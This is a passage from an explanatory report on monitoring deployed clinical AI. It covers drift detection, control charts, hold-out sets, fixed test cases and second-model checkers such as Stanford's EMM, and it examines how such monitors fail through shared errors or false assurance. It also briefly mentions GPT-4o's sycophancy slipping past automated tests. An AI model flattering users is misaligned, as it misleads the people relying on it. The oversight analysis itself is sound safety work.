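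### Pooling hospitals and sampling cases

Hospitals that use the same tool can detect a shared fault sooner by combining their results, which would help small hospitals most. Suppose ten hospitals each have 20 sepsis cases a week, and a vendor's release cuts sensitivity from 80% to 70% at all of them. A pooled chart would detect the fall in about 6 days, compared with just over four weeks for a single hospital.

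But pooling can hide a local fault. If sensitivity fell at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure would drop by one percentage point, from 80% to 79%. Even a chart designed for so small a fall would need about 15 weeks to detect it, so each hospital should keep its own chart as well. When nobody knows which data sources have changed, one method in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calculates the evidence for each possible group of affected sources and uses the highest weighted result.

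Pooling also requires hospitals to agree on labels. If one hospital counts suspected infections and another counts only confirmed ones, a change in either hospital's coding could look like a fault in the tool.

Pooling doesn't shorten label delay, but a hospital can do so by asking clinicians to review a random sample of cases straight away. Suppose labels for the tool with 400 cases a day normally take 30 days to arrive, and clinicians review ten of each day's cases by the following day. If a broken data feed raised the error rate from 5% to 50%, clinicians would detect the change after about ten cases, or two days in all. Detecting it from the usual labels would take more than a month.

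The same sample would take about 50 days to detect the rise from 5% to 7%, while a chart using all the cases would take about 34 days, even with the 30-day wait. The two approaches therefore work best together, with quick reviews to catch large faults and complete labels to catch small ones.

The sample must be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If clinicians review only the cases that look odd, they will overestimate the error rate. A purely random sample contains few patients with a rare condition, so a hospital may want to review more of the patients likely to have it and adjust for this in its calculations. Dolin and colleagues suggest active labelling, in which software picks the cases whose labels would be most informative. They also discuss substitute labels, such as readmission within 30 days in place of 90, but warn that these add noise and can become less reliable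 over time.

### Withholding some alerts

The most direct way to find out what would happen without the tool is to calculate every patient's score but hide the scores of some patients, called a hold-out set, so that the tool can't influence their treatment. If the set is random, comparing it with the other patients also shows whether the tool helps patients at all.

Withholding alerts to create a hold-out set would deprive some patients of a warning that could save them. Suppose the sepsis tool catches 80% of cases, and the hospital withholds alerts for a random 10% of patients. With 20 sepsis cases a week, about 80 patients with sepsis each year would miss an alert they would otherwise have had. The hold-out set would also contain only two sepsis cases a week, so on its own it would take about 15 weeks to reveal a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

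In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues nevertheless argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary, mainly because of problems with updating models. If a hospital retrains a model on patients whom the old model helped, the new model learns that these patients are at low risk and may underestimate the danger to similar patients. The harm from inaccurate scores can then keep growing across the whole population. They add that patients in the hold-out set can still receive every treatment, since only the score is missing.

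They compare three ways to choose the patients:

- A random sample represents the population best, but patients don't consent to losing their scores.
- Withholding scores from whole hospitals or regions treats everyone in one place alike, but makes care depend on where a patient lives.
- Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated model may be worse for groups that rarely volunteer.

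Chislett and colleagues accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if patients could be harmed by going without the score. That probably rules out a hold-out set for a sepsis tool with proven benefits. A hold-out set is easier to justify for a tool that predicts nausea, or for one whose benefits are uncertain.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) concedes that the practice appears "ethically tenuous" but sees no workable alternative in many settings. It rejects using patients who received a score but no treatment. Feng and colleagues monitor exactly those patients, but for a different purpose. Retraining a model requires an unbiased estimate of each patient's risk, which untreated patients may not provide. A hospital can still use their data to detect a fault if the bias is constant, because it only needs to see that something has changed.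 A hospital that wants an alarm can therefore often start with untreated patients and a quickly labelled sample, without withholding warnings from anyone.

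## Monitoring inputs and outputs before outcomes are known

Labels can take days or years to arrive, but a hospital has a tool's inputs and outputs as soon as the tool runs. Tracking them can reveal a broken data feed within an hour and a jump in alerts within a day. But neither inputs nor outputs show whether the tool is right. Some changes that set off monitoring alarms will turn out to be harmless, and a tool can become less accurate without setting off any.

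### Missing data, changed units and new codes

The quickest checks are for missing data. If a hospital renamed a blood test, an hourly sepsis tool would receive only blanks for that test. Some blanks are normal because doctors don't order every test for every patient, so monitoring software has to compare the share of blanks with the usual share. A jump from 30% to 100% would be obvious within the hour. Late data are harder to spot because the tool still has older values. Software can catch them by comparing the time staff took each sample with the time its result reached the tool.

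These checks have to run on the raw data, because many models fill in missing values before they calculate a score. The Toronto model in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, which predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks, reuses a patient's earlier value when a new one is missing. A monitor that checked only the filled-in data could take much longer to show that a test had disappeared from the raw data.

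A change of units can be just as easy to catch. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is about 88 times higher in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre. If a laboratory switched from one to the other, the first result would fall far outside the plausible range. A switch is harder to catch when the units differ less. Laboratories report D-dimer, a blood test for clots, in two kinds of unit, and one gives numbers about twice as high as the other. Each result would still look plausible after a switch, so a hospital would have to compare a few dozen results with earlier ones to notice the change.

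Software can also raise an alarm the first time it receives a code or category. In the Scottish study of the mammogram reader Mia, the technical data attached to the images showed that the X-ray software had been upgraded. An alarm for unfamiliar software versions could have sounded at the first image from each upgraded unit, before there were enough readings to show that Mia's recall rate had changed. It would also sound for harmless upgrades, but these are probably rare enough for staff to test each one.

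*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) distinguishes a single unusual image from data drift. An unusual image casts doubt on the model's answer for that patient, while drift may require action on the model itself. COMPOSER already marks patients with unusual data as indeterminate, and a rise in the share of these patients would be a sign of drift.

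### Alert rates, scores and overrides

Hospitals can track a tool's alert rate to detect faults that make the tool flag too many or too few patients, such as a wrong threshold or a change in the equipment. They can plot the rate over time on a control chart, which has limits marking the normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* advises hospitals to look for the cause when the rate crosses a limit, and then decide whether anything needs correcting.

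Suppose a tool handles 400 cases a day and flags 10% of them, or 40 on average. A control chart with limits at 22 and 58 alerts a day would give about one false alarm a year by chance. If the alert rate doubled to 20%, the count would almost certainly cross the upper limit on the first day. If the rate rose to only 12%, the chart would take nearly three weeks on average to detect the change, while a CUSUM chart designed for a rise that small would take between five and six days. Real counts also vary between weekdays and weekends, so a hospital should base its limits on its own records.

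Monitoring the full distribution of scores can reveal faults that barely affect the alert rate. If a broken feed gave 5% of patients the lowest possible score, the alert rate might fall only from 10% to 9.5%. But 20 patients with that score in a day would stand out if hardly anyone normally gets it.

*Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* recommends comparing distributions for a different reason. It argues that control charts don't suit breast screening because confirmed diagnoses arrive too late. That delay is a good reason not to rely on a chart of accuracy, but a chart of the recall rate needs no diagnoses and could have detected the change in Mia quickly.

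Hospitals can also track how often clinicians reject a tool's advice. With COMPOSER, for example, a nurse can answer an alert by recording that there is no sign of infection. Suppose nurses dismiss 60% of a tool's 40 daily alerts and a fault raises this to 80%. An alarm set at 33 dismissals in a day would catch the fault in two or three days on average, before COMPOSER's labels were complete. It would raise less than one false alarm a year.

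Overrides are also useful because clinicians know things that the tool's data don't include, such as how ill a patient looks. But the override rate depends on the clinicians as well as the tool. Alert fatigue can raise it, and automation bias can keep it low. It also doesn't capture patients who should have triggered an alert but didn't. If staff acknowledge only 13% of alerts, as at the health system Mirugwe describes, the hospital has few responses to count.

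### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) summarises how much a distribution has changed. To calculate it, software sorts cases into bins, such as ranges of scores, and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share in an earlier period:

PSI = sum over all bins of (recent share − earlier share) × ln(recent share ÷ earlier share)

Suppose again that the alert rate doubles from 10% to 20%. With one bin for patients with an alert and one for patients without, the calculation is:

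- Alert: (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.069
- No alert: (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = 0.012
- PSI = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.08

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose that hospitals investigate when PSI exceeds 0.1 and retrain the model when it exceeds 0.2. Under this rule, a doubling of the alert rate from 10% to 20% would not prompt an investigation, because the rate would have to pass 21% before PSI reached 0.1. The control chart would detect the same doubling on the first day. If the alert rate halved to 5%, PSI would be only 0.04, even though the tool might be missing many sick patients.

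A PSI check could have missed the Scottish upgrade too. A rise in Mia's recall rate from 13% to 24%, the smallest rise that fits the monthly figures, also gives a PSI of 0.08. Merging bins can only lower PSI or leave it the same, so a hospital that sorted Mia's scores into ten bins instead of two would probably have got a higher value.

PSI also doesn't adjust for the number of cases. A value of 0.08 is strong evidence of a change if it comes from 400 cases but weak evidence if it comes from 20. With ten equally full bins and 100 recent cases, PSI would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 cases, this would almost never happen.

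PSI also has no finite value when a bin was empty in the earlier period, as happens when a hospital installs a new model of scanner. For such categories, Merkow and colleagues used the Hellinger distance, which does not have this problem.

Al-Horani and Tadesse's thresholds belong to STRAICS, their framework for overseeing clinical AI. It also calls for a review after any of these changes:

- The AUC falls by more than 5%. AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.
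- The calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, deviates by more than 20%.
- The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, rises by more than 15%.

All three need labels, so only PSI can give an early warning. Al-Horani and Tadesse also recommend retraining every 6 to 12 months with data from at least 5,000 patient encounters. They sort alarms into yellow (investigate), orange (recalibrate) and red (return to an earlier version), and combine several measures into a weighted score to reduce false alarms. They say each institution must adjust the thresholds to its patients and the risk it will accept. The examples above suggest that the thresholds should also depend on the number of bins and cases.

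Retraining whenever PSI passes 0.2 could make matters worse. If the cause were a renamed blood test, the new model would learn to ignore the test, when the hospital only needed to repair the data feed. Al-Horani and Tadesse's procedure should prevent this, because staff look for the cause before choosing a response. The evidence for retraining after drift is also hard to judge. The Toronto study reports that retraining raised AUC by 0.44 compared with a locked model during the pandemic. This can hardly be right, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

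### How quickly drift monitors work

Many drift monitors use a two-sample test, which compares a batch of recent cases with a batch of earlier ones. It calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if both batches came from the same population. For a single numeric variable, such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For images, a neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, and the test compares the lists.

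How long this takes depends mostly on how many cases the test needs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) simulated shifts in 130,486 retinal photographs from an American eye-screening dataset. The best of its three methods trained a network to tell new images from old ones. If the network could do this better than chance, the images had changed. The last column is based on an illustrative rate of 100 photographs a day at a screening service.

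| Simulated shift | New images needed | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| To images too poor to interpret | 150 | 1.5 days |
| To patients with other eye conditions only | 1,000 | 10 days |
| To the lowest acceptable image quality only | 1,000 | 10 days |
| To women only | 30,500, for a 79% chance of detection | 10 months |

A hospital could notice in far less than ten months that all its patients were women, because their sex is in their records. In this dataset, 60% of the images came from women, so about ten women in a row would already be suspicious. Hospitals should therefore check recorded details directly and use image comparisons only for changes that the records don't show.

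Koch and colleagues accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, so a hospital that ran the test weekly would get two or three false alarms a year.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, Canada. They simulated some shifts in patient mix by replacing part of a sample with X-rays from one kind of patient. With 500 images, their test didn't detect any of the increases in male patients they tried. With 4,000 images, it detected the increase once they had replaced 40% of the sample with X-rays from men. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

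The test was also more sensitive to some age groups than others. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set off the alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. A hospital that relied on this test might detect a change among its younger patients much sooner than one among its older patients.

Real shifts are harder to study because researchers rarely know exactly when one began. Merkow and colleagues could roughly date the start of the pandemic in Boston because Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. Their monitor, MMC+, combines changes in the images, the data attached to them and the model's outputs into one score. They set the alarm threshold in advance, aiming for false alarms in at most 1% of periods. The score began to climb in mid-March, but their results imply that it didn't cross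 the threshold until about 27 days after the declaration.

Much of that delay came from averaging. The monitor produced a score every day, but each score covered the previous 30 days, so the first scores after the declaration were based mostly on X-rays taken before it. Averaging over 15 days shortened the delay but made the scores less certain.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 234 periods before the declaration. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each period shared 29 of its 30 days with the next, and some periods came from the months used to set the baseline. Merkow and colleagues also tried two common methods based on p-values, but both gave frequent false alarms because they reacted to trivial differences.

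The length of the period compared can also determine whether a monitor detects a shift. The Toronto researchers' test found no change when they compared the whole pandemic period with the years before it, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they compared 14 days at a time.

Some simulations make detection look easier than it is likely to be in a hospital. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested control charts on a simulated stream of 100 images a day for 60 days. The charts detected a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's, but radiologists would probably have noticed that change without them.

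### Harmless shifts and hidden errors

The main objection to all these methods is that a visible change in the data and a fall in accuracy can each happen without the other.

There is good evidence that data can shift without much effect on accuracy. When COVID-19 arrived in Ontario, Kore and colleagues' test detected the data shift after a delay, but the X-ray model's average AUC across 14 findings barely changed. The average could have hidden real changes, because a fall in AUC for one finding, such as enlarged hearts in Boston, can cancel out a rise for another.

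Averages across patients can also hide worse performance in a subgroup. After one Toronto hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the model's AUC was 0.12 lower among patients with respiratory diseases. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, recommends monitoring subgroups separately for this reason.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection more directly with models that read chest X-rays. Such a model turns each image into a list of internal numbers, and its final layer uses these to calculate the outputs. The team changed the internal numbers in ways that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same and the changes could not have affected any patient. A monitor of the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

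They found the opposite problem in a second experiment with two other models, whose outputs they deliberately shifted. In the four tests with the larger shifts, the Brier score got worse and the output monitor raised an alarm, but the monitor of the internal numbers didn't.

Monitoring outputs isn't always better. Badea and colleagues also applied 30 artificial changes to the images, such as blur and lower contrast, and compared how well each monitor predicted the resulting drop in the model's performance. The average change in the model's predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, with less than half the error of a simple baseline. But a monitor of the model's internal numbers best predicted the loss of AUC. All the shifts were artificial, and the two main models fell short of the quality the team had required in advance, so the experiment can't show how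 often either problem occurs in hospitals.

Merkow and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy can also fall before a drift alarm sounds. Their figures for enlarged hearts show that accuracy was outside its normal range for 29% of the time that their drift score was below the threshold, although they write that it stayed within the range. This comes to about four weeks, probably those between the start of the pandemic and the alarm. Tracking the model's accuracy might have raised an alarm sooner in this case, because radiologists' reports supplied the labels.

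Pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so a locked model's outputs don't change either, and monitoring them can't detect the shift. Suppose a hospital starts giving patients a preventive drug that isn't recorded in the tool's data, and half as many of them deteriorate. The records and scores would look the same, but patients with a predicted risk of 40% would now have a true risk of 20%. Clinicians who knew about the drug might override the tool more often, but otherwise only labels would reveal the change.

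A drift alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to check accuracy. Kore and colleagues suggest paying for new labels when the data have shifted, which costs less than labelling cases continuously. But a hospital that labelled cases only after a drift alarm would miss concept shift, so it should also review some cases regularly.

The data behind an alarm can also help staff find the cause. Starting around June 2020, the share of X-rays that staff in Boston took from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger in these images, which could explain much of the model's trouble with enlarged hearts.

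Once staff have dealt with a shift, they can reset the monitor to treat the new data as normal. When Merkow and colleagues did this with data from late 2020, the drift score returned to its usual range. The reset changes only the monitor, though they describe it as restoring the model's stability. If a hospital reset the monitor without checking the model's accuracy, the alarm would stop while the model went on misreading enlarged hearts.

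### Fixed test cases for text generators

A tool that writes notes has no alert rate to track. Counting blank or unusually short notes can catch crude failures, such as the empty answers in *IatroBench*, but not a fluent note with the wrong dose. To look for such errors, a hospital can keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them every day and after every version change:

1. Clinicians write a set of invented consultations and list the facts that each note must contain and the errors it must avoid.
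2. Software sends the consultations through the tool with the same settings that clinicians use.
3. It checks each note against the list and compares the results with earlier runs.

Testing the model on a fixed set of cases involves no label delay, because clinicians have already decided what a correct note looks like. Because the cases never change, shifts in the patient population can't explain a change in the results. Staff can measure the model's ordinary randomness by running every case several times before the tool goes live.

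Suppose 100 of the test consultations mention an allergy, and the tool normally omits it from one note. A fault raises this to six. If the alarm sounds at five or more omissions, a daily run would have about a 70% chance of catching the fault on the first day and would give a false alarm every nine or ten months.

This calculation assumes that the fault affects notes at random. If the fault affected only consultations with an interpreter, and the test set contained none, the hospital could rerun the set for a year without finding it. Rerunning the same 100 cases every day therefore gives much less evidence than checking 100 new ones.

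Staff also need to compare results case by case, because the overall score can stay steady while new mistakes appear, as happened with GPT-4 in the Chinese heart-scan trial. A new version that fixes ten spelling errors but omits one allergy would score better overall and could be more dangerous.

Test cases reveal only the problems someone thought to include, which is why OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. A hospital can add a case after each fault it discovers, but this helps only if the fault returns. Some qualities are also hard to score automatically. Software can easily check whether a note mentions penicillin, but a clinician or perhaps a second model has to judge whether a summary is misleading.

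Fixed cases also miss most upstream changes. A note-writing tool could pass every test on typed consultations while a new microphone garbled the real ones. Similarly, if the Scottish researchers had rerun old mammograms through Mia after the upgrade, the scores would have been the same as before, because the problem lay in the new images. But from the unchanged scores and the higher recall rate, they could still have concluded that Mia itself hadn't changed and that they should look at the X-ray units.

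Tests can also miss faults because of timing. A test that runs once a day has a one-in-four chance of running during a six-hour fault. When a company introduces a new version gradually, as OpenAI did over two days with GPT-4o, the test account may still be using the old version after some clinicians have moved to the new one. The hospital can reduce this risk by recording the model version behind every note, if the vendor discloses it, and rerunning the tests as soon as a new version appears.

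## Checking each output with a second model

A second model can check each output before the clinician sees it or at the same time. It can flag a particular result as wrong, whereas drift monitors and fixed test cases can only show that the tool has changed. In principle, this cuts the detection delay to almost nothing because the checker could flag the first wrong result that a fault produces, but the actual delay depends on how many of the tool's errors it catches.

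### How the Ensembled Monitoring Model works

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), a Stanford University system that checks tools for detecting bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. EMM is designed for commercial tools. Hospitals can see these tools' answers but not their weights, training data or intermediate calculations, and most earlier ways of estimating a model's confidence need at least one of those three.

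EMM gets around this by doing the same task again:

1. Five separate neural networks read the same scan as the vendor's tool.
2. Each network answers yes or no.
3. Software counts how many of the five agree with the tool, which gives a score of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.
4. The radiologist sees green for more confidence in the tool's result than usual, yellow for about the same, or red for less.

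A result is always green when all five networks agree with it. A positive result turns red if two or fewer agree, but a negative result turns red only if none do, meaning all five detected a bleed.

The networks have different designs and were trained on 18,370 labelled scans from a public dataset. Fang and colleagues then tested EMM on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed. Results were similar for the two tools they checked, one cleared by the FDA and one open-source. The figures below are for the FDA-cleared tool.

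On these scans, the tool found 783 of 1,315 bleeds (60%) and reported a bleed in 60 of the 1,604 scans that had none. It was right on 80% of all scans and on 91% of those where the five networks fully agreed with it, so a green light is some evidence that the tool is right.

### Gains and false alarms

Bleeds are less common in most hospital departments than in the test set, so Fang and colleagues resampled their data to estimate what would happen if 30%, 15% or 5% of patients had one. They assumed that radiologists would recheck every red result and always get it right. As bleeds became rarer, the gain in accuracy for positive results grew from 4.7% to 11% to 38%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 0.89% to 0.45% to 0.14%. For negative results, the gain shrank from 3.4% to 1.4% to 0.41%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 1.3% to 1.4%.

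The 38% is a relative gain on images where the tool reported a bleed, although Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes it as a gain on images that contain one. When 5% of patients have a bleed, this gain raises the share of the tool's positive results that are right from about 46% to about 63%.

The gains and the false-alarm rates also can't be compared directly. The gains are relative to the tool's accuracy on positive or negative results, while the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. Converting both into approximate counts per 1,000 scans gives a clearer picture:

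| Patients with a bleed | Wrong positive results | Of these, flagged red | False alarms on positive results | Missed bleeds | Of these, flagged red | False alarms on negative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26 | 8 | 9 | 121 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 32 | 10 | 5 | 61 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 36 | 11 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 14 |

Alerts on positive results work best when bleeds are rare. At 5% prevalence, EMM flags 11 wrong results for about one false alarm. Fang and colleagues conclude that the gains on positive results outweigh the false alarms at every prevalence, but at 30% EMM raises about as many false alarms as it flags wrong results.

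Alerts on negative results follow the opposite pattern. When fewer patients have a bleed, the tool has fewer bleeds to miss, and more correct negative results can set off a false alarm. If only 1% of patients had a bleed, and the tool and EMM otherwise performed as before, EMM would flag one missed bleed in roughly every 1,300 scans, with about 20 false alarms for each missed bleed it flagged.

Even so, a hospital might accept 14 unnecessary second looks to find four missed bleeds, since a second look may take only minutes and a missed bleed can be fatal. But radiologists read every scan and would find many of these bleeds without help, so an alert on a negative result helps a patient only if the radiologist would have missed the bleed too. The study used stored scans and didn't measure how often that happens.

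It is also unclear which departments would benefit. Fang and colleagues say that about 30% of emergency patients at Stanford have bleeds. But in their own count of 8,935 scans from 2024, bleeds appeared in 6.5% of emergency scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans. If the count is right, alerts on negative results would be most useful for inpatients and would mostly be false in the emergency department.

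### Errors that the tool and the checker share

A common objection to this design is that the checker may fail on the same cases as the tool. EMM's results can be used to estimate how often this happens. All five networks detected 632 (81%) of the 783 bleeds that the tool caught. Of the 532 bleeds that it missed, all five detected only about 19%, judging by the published gains. None of the five detected 117 (22%). A missed bleed was therefore slightly more likely to get a green light than a red one. The other 59% got a yellow light, which gives the radiologist no particular reason to look again.

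Across all the bleeds in the test set, the five networks were unanimous on about 56%. If their errors had been unrelated to the tool's, they would have flagged about 56% of the missed bleeds as well. In the bottom row of the table, they would have caught 11 of the 20 instead of four. A checker's accuracy on ordinary cases can thus be a poor guide to how well it catches errors:

share of outputs that are wrong and not flagged = P(tool is wrong) × P(no flag | tool is wrong)

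To estimate the last term, a hospital has to test the checker on the tool's actual mistakes.

Fang and colleagues found that most of the scans that the tool and all five networks got wrong showed either a very subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one, such as a tumour or a calcium deposit. In a smaller set of 281 scans, bleed size was the strongest predictor of agreement when a bleed was present. These cases are hard, so buying a checker from a different company might not help much. Shared training data could also contribute to the shared errors, since Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the commercial tool was trained on the same public dataset as EMM.

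If EMM used a more sensitive threshold, marking a negative result red whenever even one network disagreed, it would flag 78% of missed bleeds. But with bleeds in 5% of patients, it would also raise about 410 false alarms per 1,000 scans.

The problem could be worse when both systems are built on the same foundation model. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission discussion site, argues that an AI monitor is often the same model as the system it monitors, with different instructions, so the two have the same weaknesses. The piece includes no measurements and isn't specifically about medicine, but EMM shows that errors can overlap heavily even when a separate team builds the checker.

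The best response is probably to use a checker that works differently from the tool. A fluent but mistaken explanation won't affect a fixed rule that blocks a drug when a patient's potassium is too high. Rules have gaps too, but these are less likely to coincide with a language model's errors. For image readers, Fang and colleagues suggest another remedy, training the checker on artificial examples of difficult cases.

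### When the tool or the scans change

EMM could also help a hospital detect faults that begin after a release. If a vendor's update made the tool worse, its agreement with the five unchanged networks would drop from the first affected scans. Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement over days, weeks or months, which needs no labels.

Suppose a hospital does 100 head scans a day, the five networks normally fully agree with the tool on 55 of them, and a faulty release cuts this to 35. If an alarm sounds whenever they fully agree on 40 or fewer scans in a day, the hospital has almost a 90% chance of catching the fault on the first day, with fewer than one false alarm a year.

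Upstream changes are harder to catch with a second model, because new scanner software alters the images for both the tool and the checker. If the Scottish mammography upgrade had raised a checker's scores along with Mia's, the two would have kept agreeing while both flagged too many women for recall. The upgrade could also have affected only the checker and set off an alarm about a tool that was working normally.

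### Language models as checkers

A language model can check a clinical note by comparing its text with other records, which a panel of networks that answer yes or no can't do. It can also help monitor an image-reading tool by comparing the tool's result with the radiologist's finished report.

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues) examined whether ChatGPT-4 Turbo could automate the monitoring of Aidoc, a commercial tool that detects brain bleeds. The study used 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices, taken between December 2023 and May 2024. Few hospitals could pay people to review that many cases. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) write in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* that most buyers of commercial AI can't measure its performance independently and have to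 rely on the vendor. They built a prototype from off-the-shelf components that continuously measures the performance of a tool for detecting brain bleeds.

Akshay Chaudhari, who co-led the work on EMM, points out in Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that comparing a tool's output with the final report works only in retrospect. The comparison can't warn the radiologist who is reading the scan. It could still shorten label delay considerably, because a hospital could add each comparison to a CUSUM chart as soon as the report was finished. But the report isn't a fully independent label, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong result from the tool will repeat the error in the report.

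A language model that checks notes could split each one into separate statements and look for evidence of each in the patient's record. Developers can test such a checker by asking physicians to judge the same statements and calculating how often the two agree. The agreement rate can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose 100 notes contain 5,000 statements, 100 of them wrong, and the checker flags 80 of the wrong statements and 147 correct ones. It agrees with the physicians on 96.7% of statements, while a checker that approved everything would agree with them on 98% and catch no errors.

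A hospital should ask what share of wrong statements the checker catches and how many false flags it raises. In this invented example, the checker catches 80% of wrong statements, but clinicians would see more than two flags per note, about two-thirds of them false.

The record also limits what the checker can confirm. If a patient says during a visit that she stopped her tablets last week, a correct note will contradict the medication list. If the record wrongly lists an allergy and the note repeats it, the checker will find support for the error. Comparing the note with a recording of the visit would help in both cases, though speech recognition makes mistakes too.

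### Supervisory agents and the ARPA-H programmes

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has awarded contracts for a more ambitious version of this design under ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme to develop AI agents for people with heart disease. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) says the agents should be able to change prescriptions on their own for conditions such as high blood pressure and heart failure. It also calls for a separate supervisory agent that monitors them in real time, can control them and works for any disease.

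Stanford won the contract for the supervisory agent. Its design has three stages, each of which uses more computing power than the last:

1. A filter looks for unusual outputs.
2. A set of rules screens for unsafe ones.
3. An auditing agent researches the case and gives a reason for its judgement of each claim.

This should allow quick checks on everything and slow checks on a few suspicious cases. But an error that looks ordinary and breaks no rule might never reach the third stage. For example, the hypothetical agent described earlier started doubling the dose of one drug after an update to the drug list. If the doubled dose was still within the approved range, each prescription could look acceptable on its own. A simple daily count of dose increases would reveal the fault, so the supervisory agent would need to check for patterns across patients as well as checking single decisions.

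Two of the three companies building the heart agents also plan to keep a language model from making the final decision. Updoc's system will check each proposed action against approved protocols before carrying it out. Atman Health (2026) uses a language model to talk to patients and read records, but leaves clinical decisions to a rule-based engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria. Atman's co-founder Rahul Deo says a single wrong adjustment can send a patient with heart failure to the emergency department. A check that runs an hour after the prescription may therefore come too late.

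So far, ADVOCATE has plans and contracts but no clinical results. The companies building the heart agents have 24 months from the award, until around September 2028, to apply for FDA authorisation. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the technology independently, and Kaiser Permanente plans silent trials followed by randomised ones. This work could eventually show whether supervision prevents harm. ARPA-H said at the programme's launch that the supervisory agent "will ensure" that clinical agents give safe and effective recommendations, but no monitor is likely to achieve that. EMM, for example, flags only about a fifth of missed bleeds.

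ARPA-H has a second programme for clinical AI more generally. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* says the programme's tools should detect when a model gets worse, identify the cause and correct the problem without human oversight. They should also show clinicians how uncertain each output is. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* says teams must start with two clinical uses, each at three sites, and add two more uses in the second phase.

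These are also aims. The COMPOSER team at UC San Diego recalculates its tool's accuracy every two weeks, so the programme page is wrong that no clinical AI model is currently tested regularly while in use. Correcting models without human oversight would also make it easier to retrain a working model to fit a broken data feed.

### Keeping the checker reliable

A checker is another AI model, so it can drift and needs updates. EMM's networks were trained on a dataset released in 2019, and scanners and patients have changed since then. Fang and colleagues suggest periodically retraining the networks on labels that language models extract from radiology reports. Each update could introduce a fault, so a sudden drop in agreement might come from the checker instead of the tool.

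Retraining also takes a lot of data. EMM's performance generally improved with more training scans until it levelled off between about 4,600 and 10,000. But when only 5% of patients had a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues think the larger networks had adapted too closely to the training data, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. A hospital would therefore have to test a checker on its own patients before relying on it.

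The checker may also work better for some patients than for others. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that EMM's performance differed by sex, age and race, but they give no figures. They suspect that the training data included too few patients from some groups or didn't match the test patients. If the tool and the checker both perform poorly for the same group, those patients will have more missed bleeds and fewer warnings.

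Checkers also add alerts. If 5% of patients had bleeds, EMM would flag about 3% of scans, and half of those flags would be false alarms. That is manageable for one tool, but a hospital with 20 tools each producing 100 outputs a day would get about 60 flags a day at the same rate, which could contribute to alert fatigue. Fang and colleagues hope green lights will make up for the extra work by letting radiologists spend less effort on easy scans.

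But green lights could also give false assurance. A radiologist who sees that the tool and five other networks found nothing may look less carefully and miss a bleed they would otherwise have found. Of the scans with that result, 117 showed a bleed. The green light is still informative on average, because in a population where 5% of patients have a bleed, just under 1% of green negative results would be wrong, compared with about 2% of all the tool's negative results.

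The same false assurance can affect a whole hospital if managers cut back on audits because software is checking every case. Hospitals can guard against this by rerunning cases the tool is known to have got wrong and counting how many the checker flags. Those cases include only errors that somebody has already found, so radiologists should also reread a random sample of green scans without seeing either model's answer. If they reread 200 negative ones from that population, they would expect to find about two missed bleeds.

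## Stopping a faulty tool and slowing the release of changes

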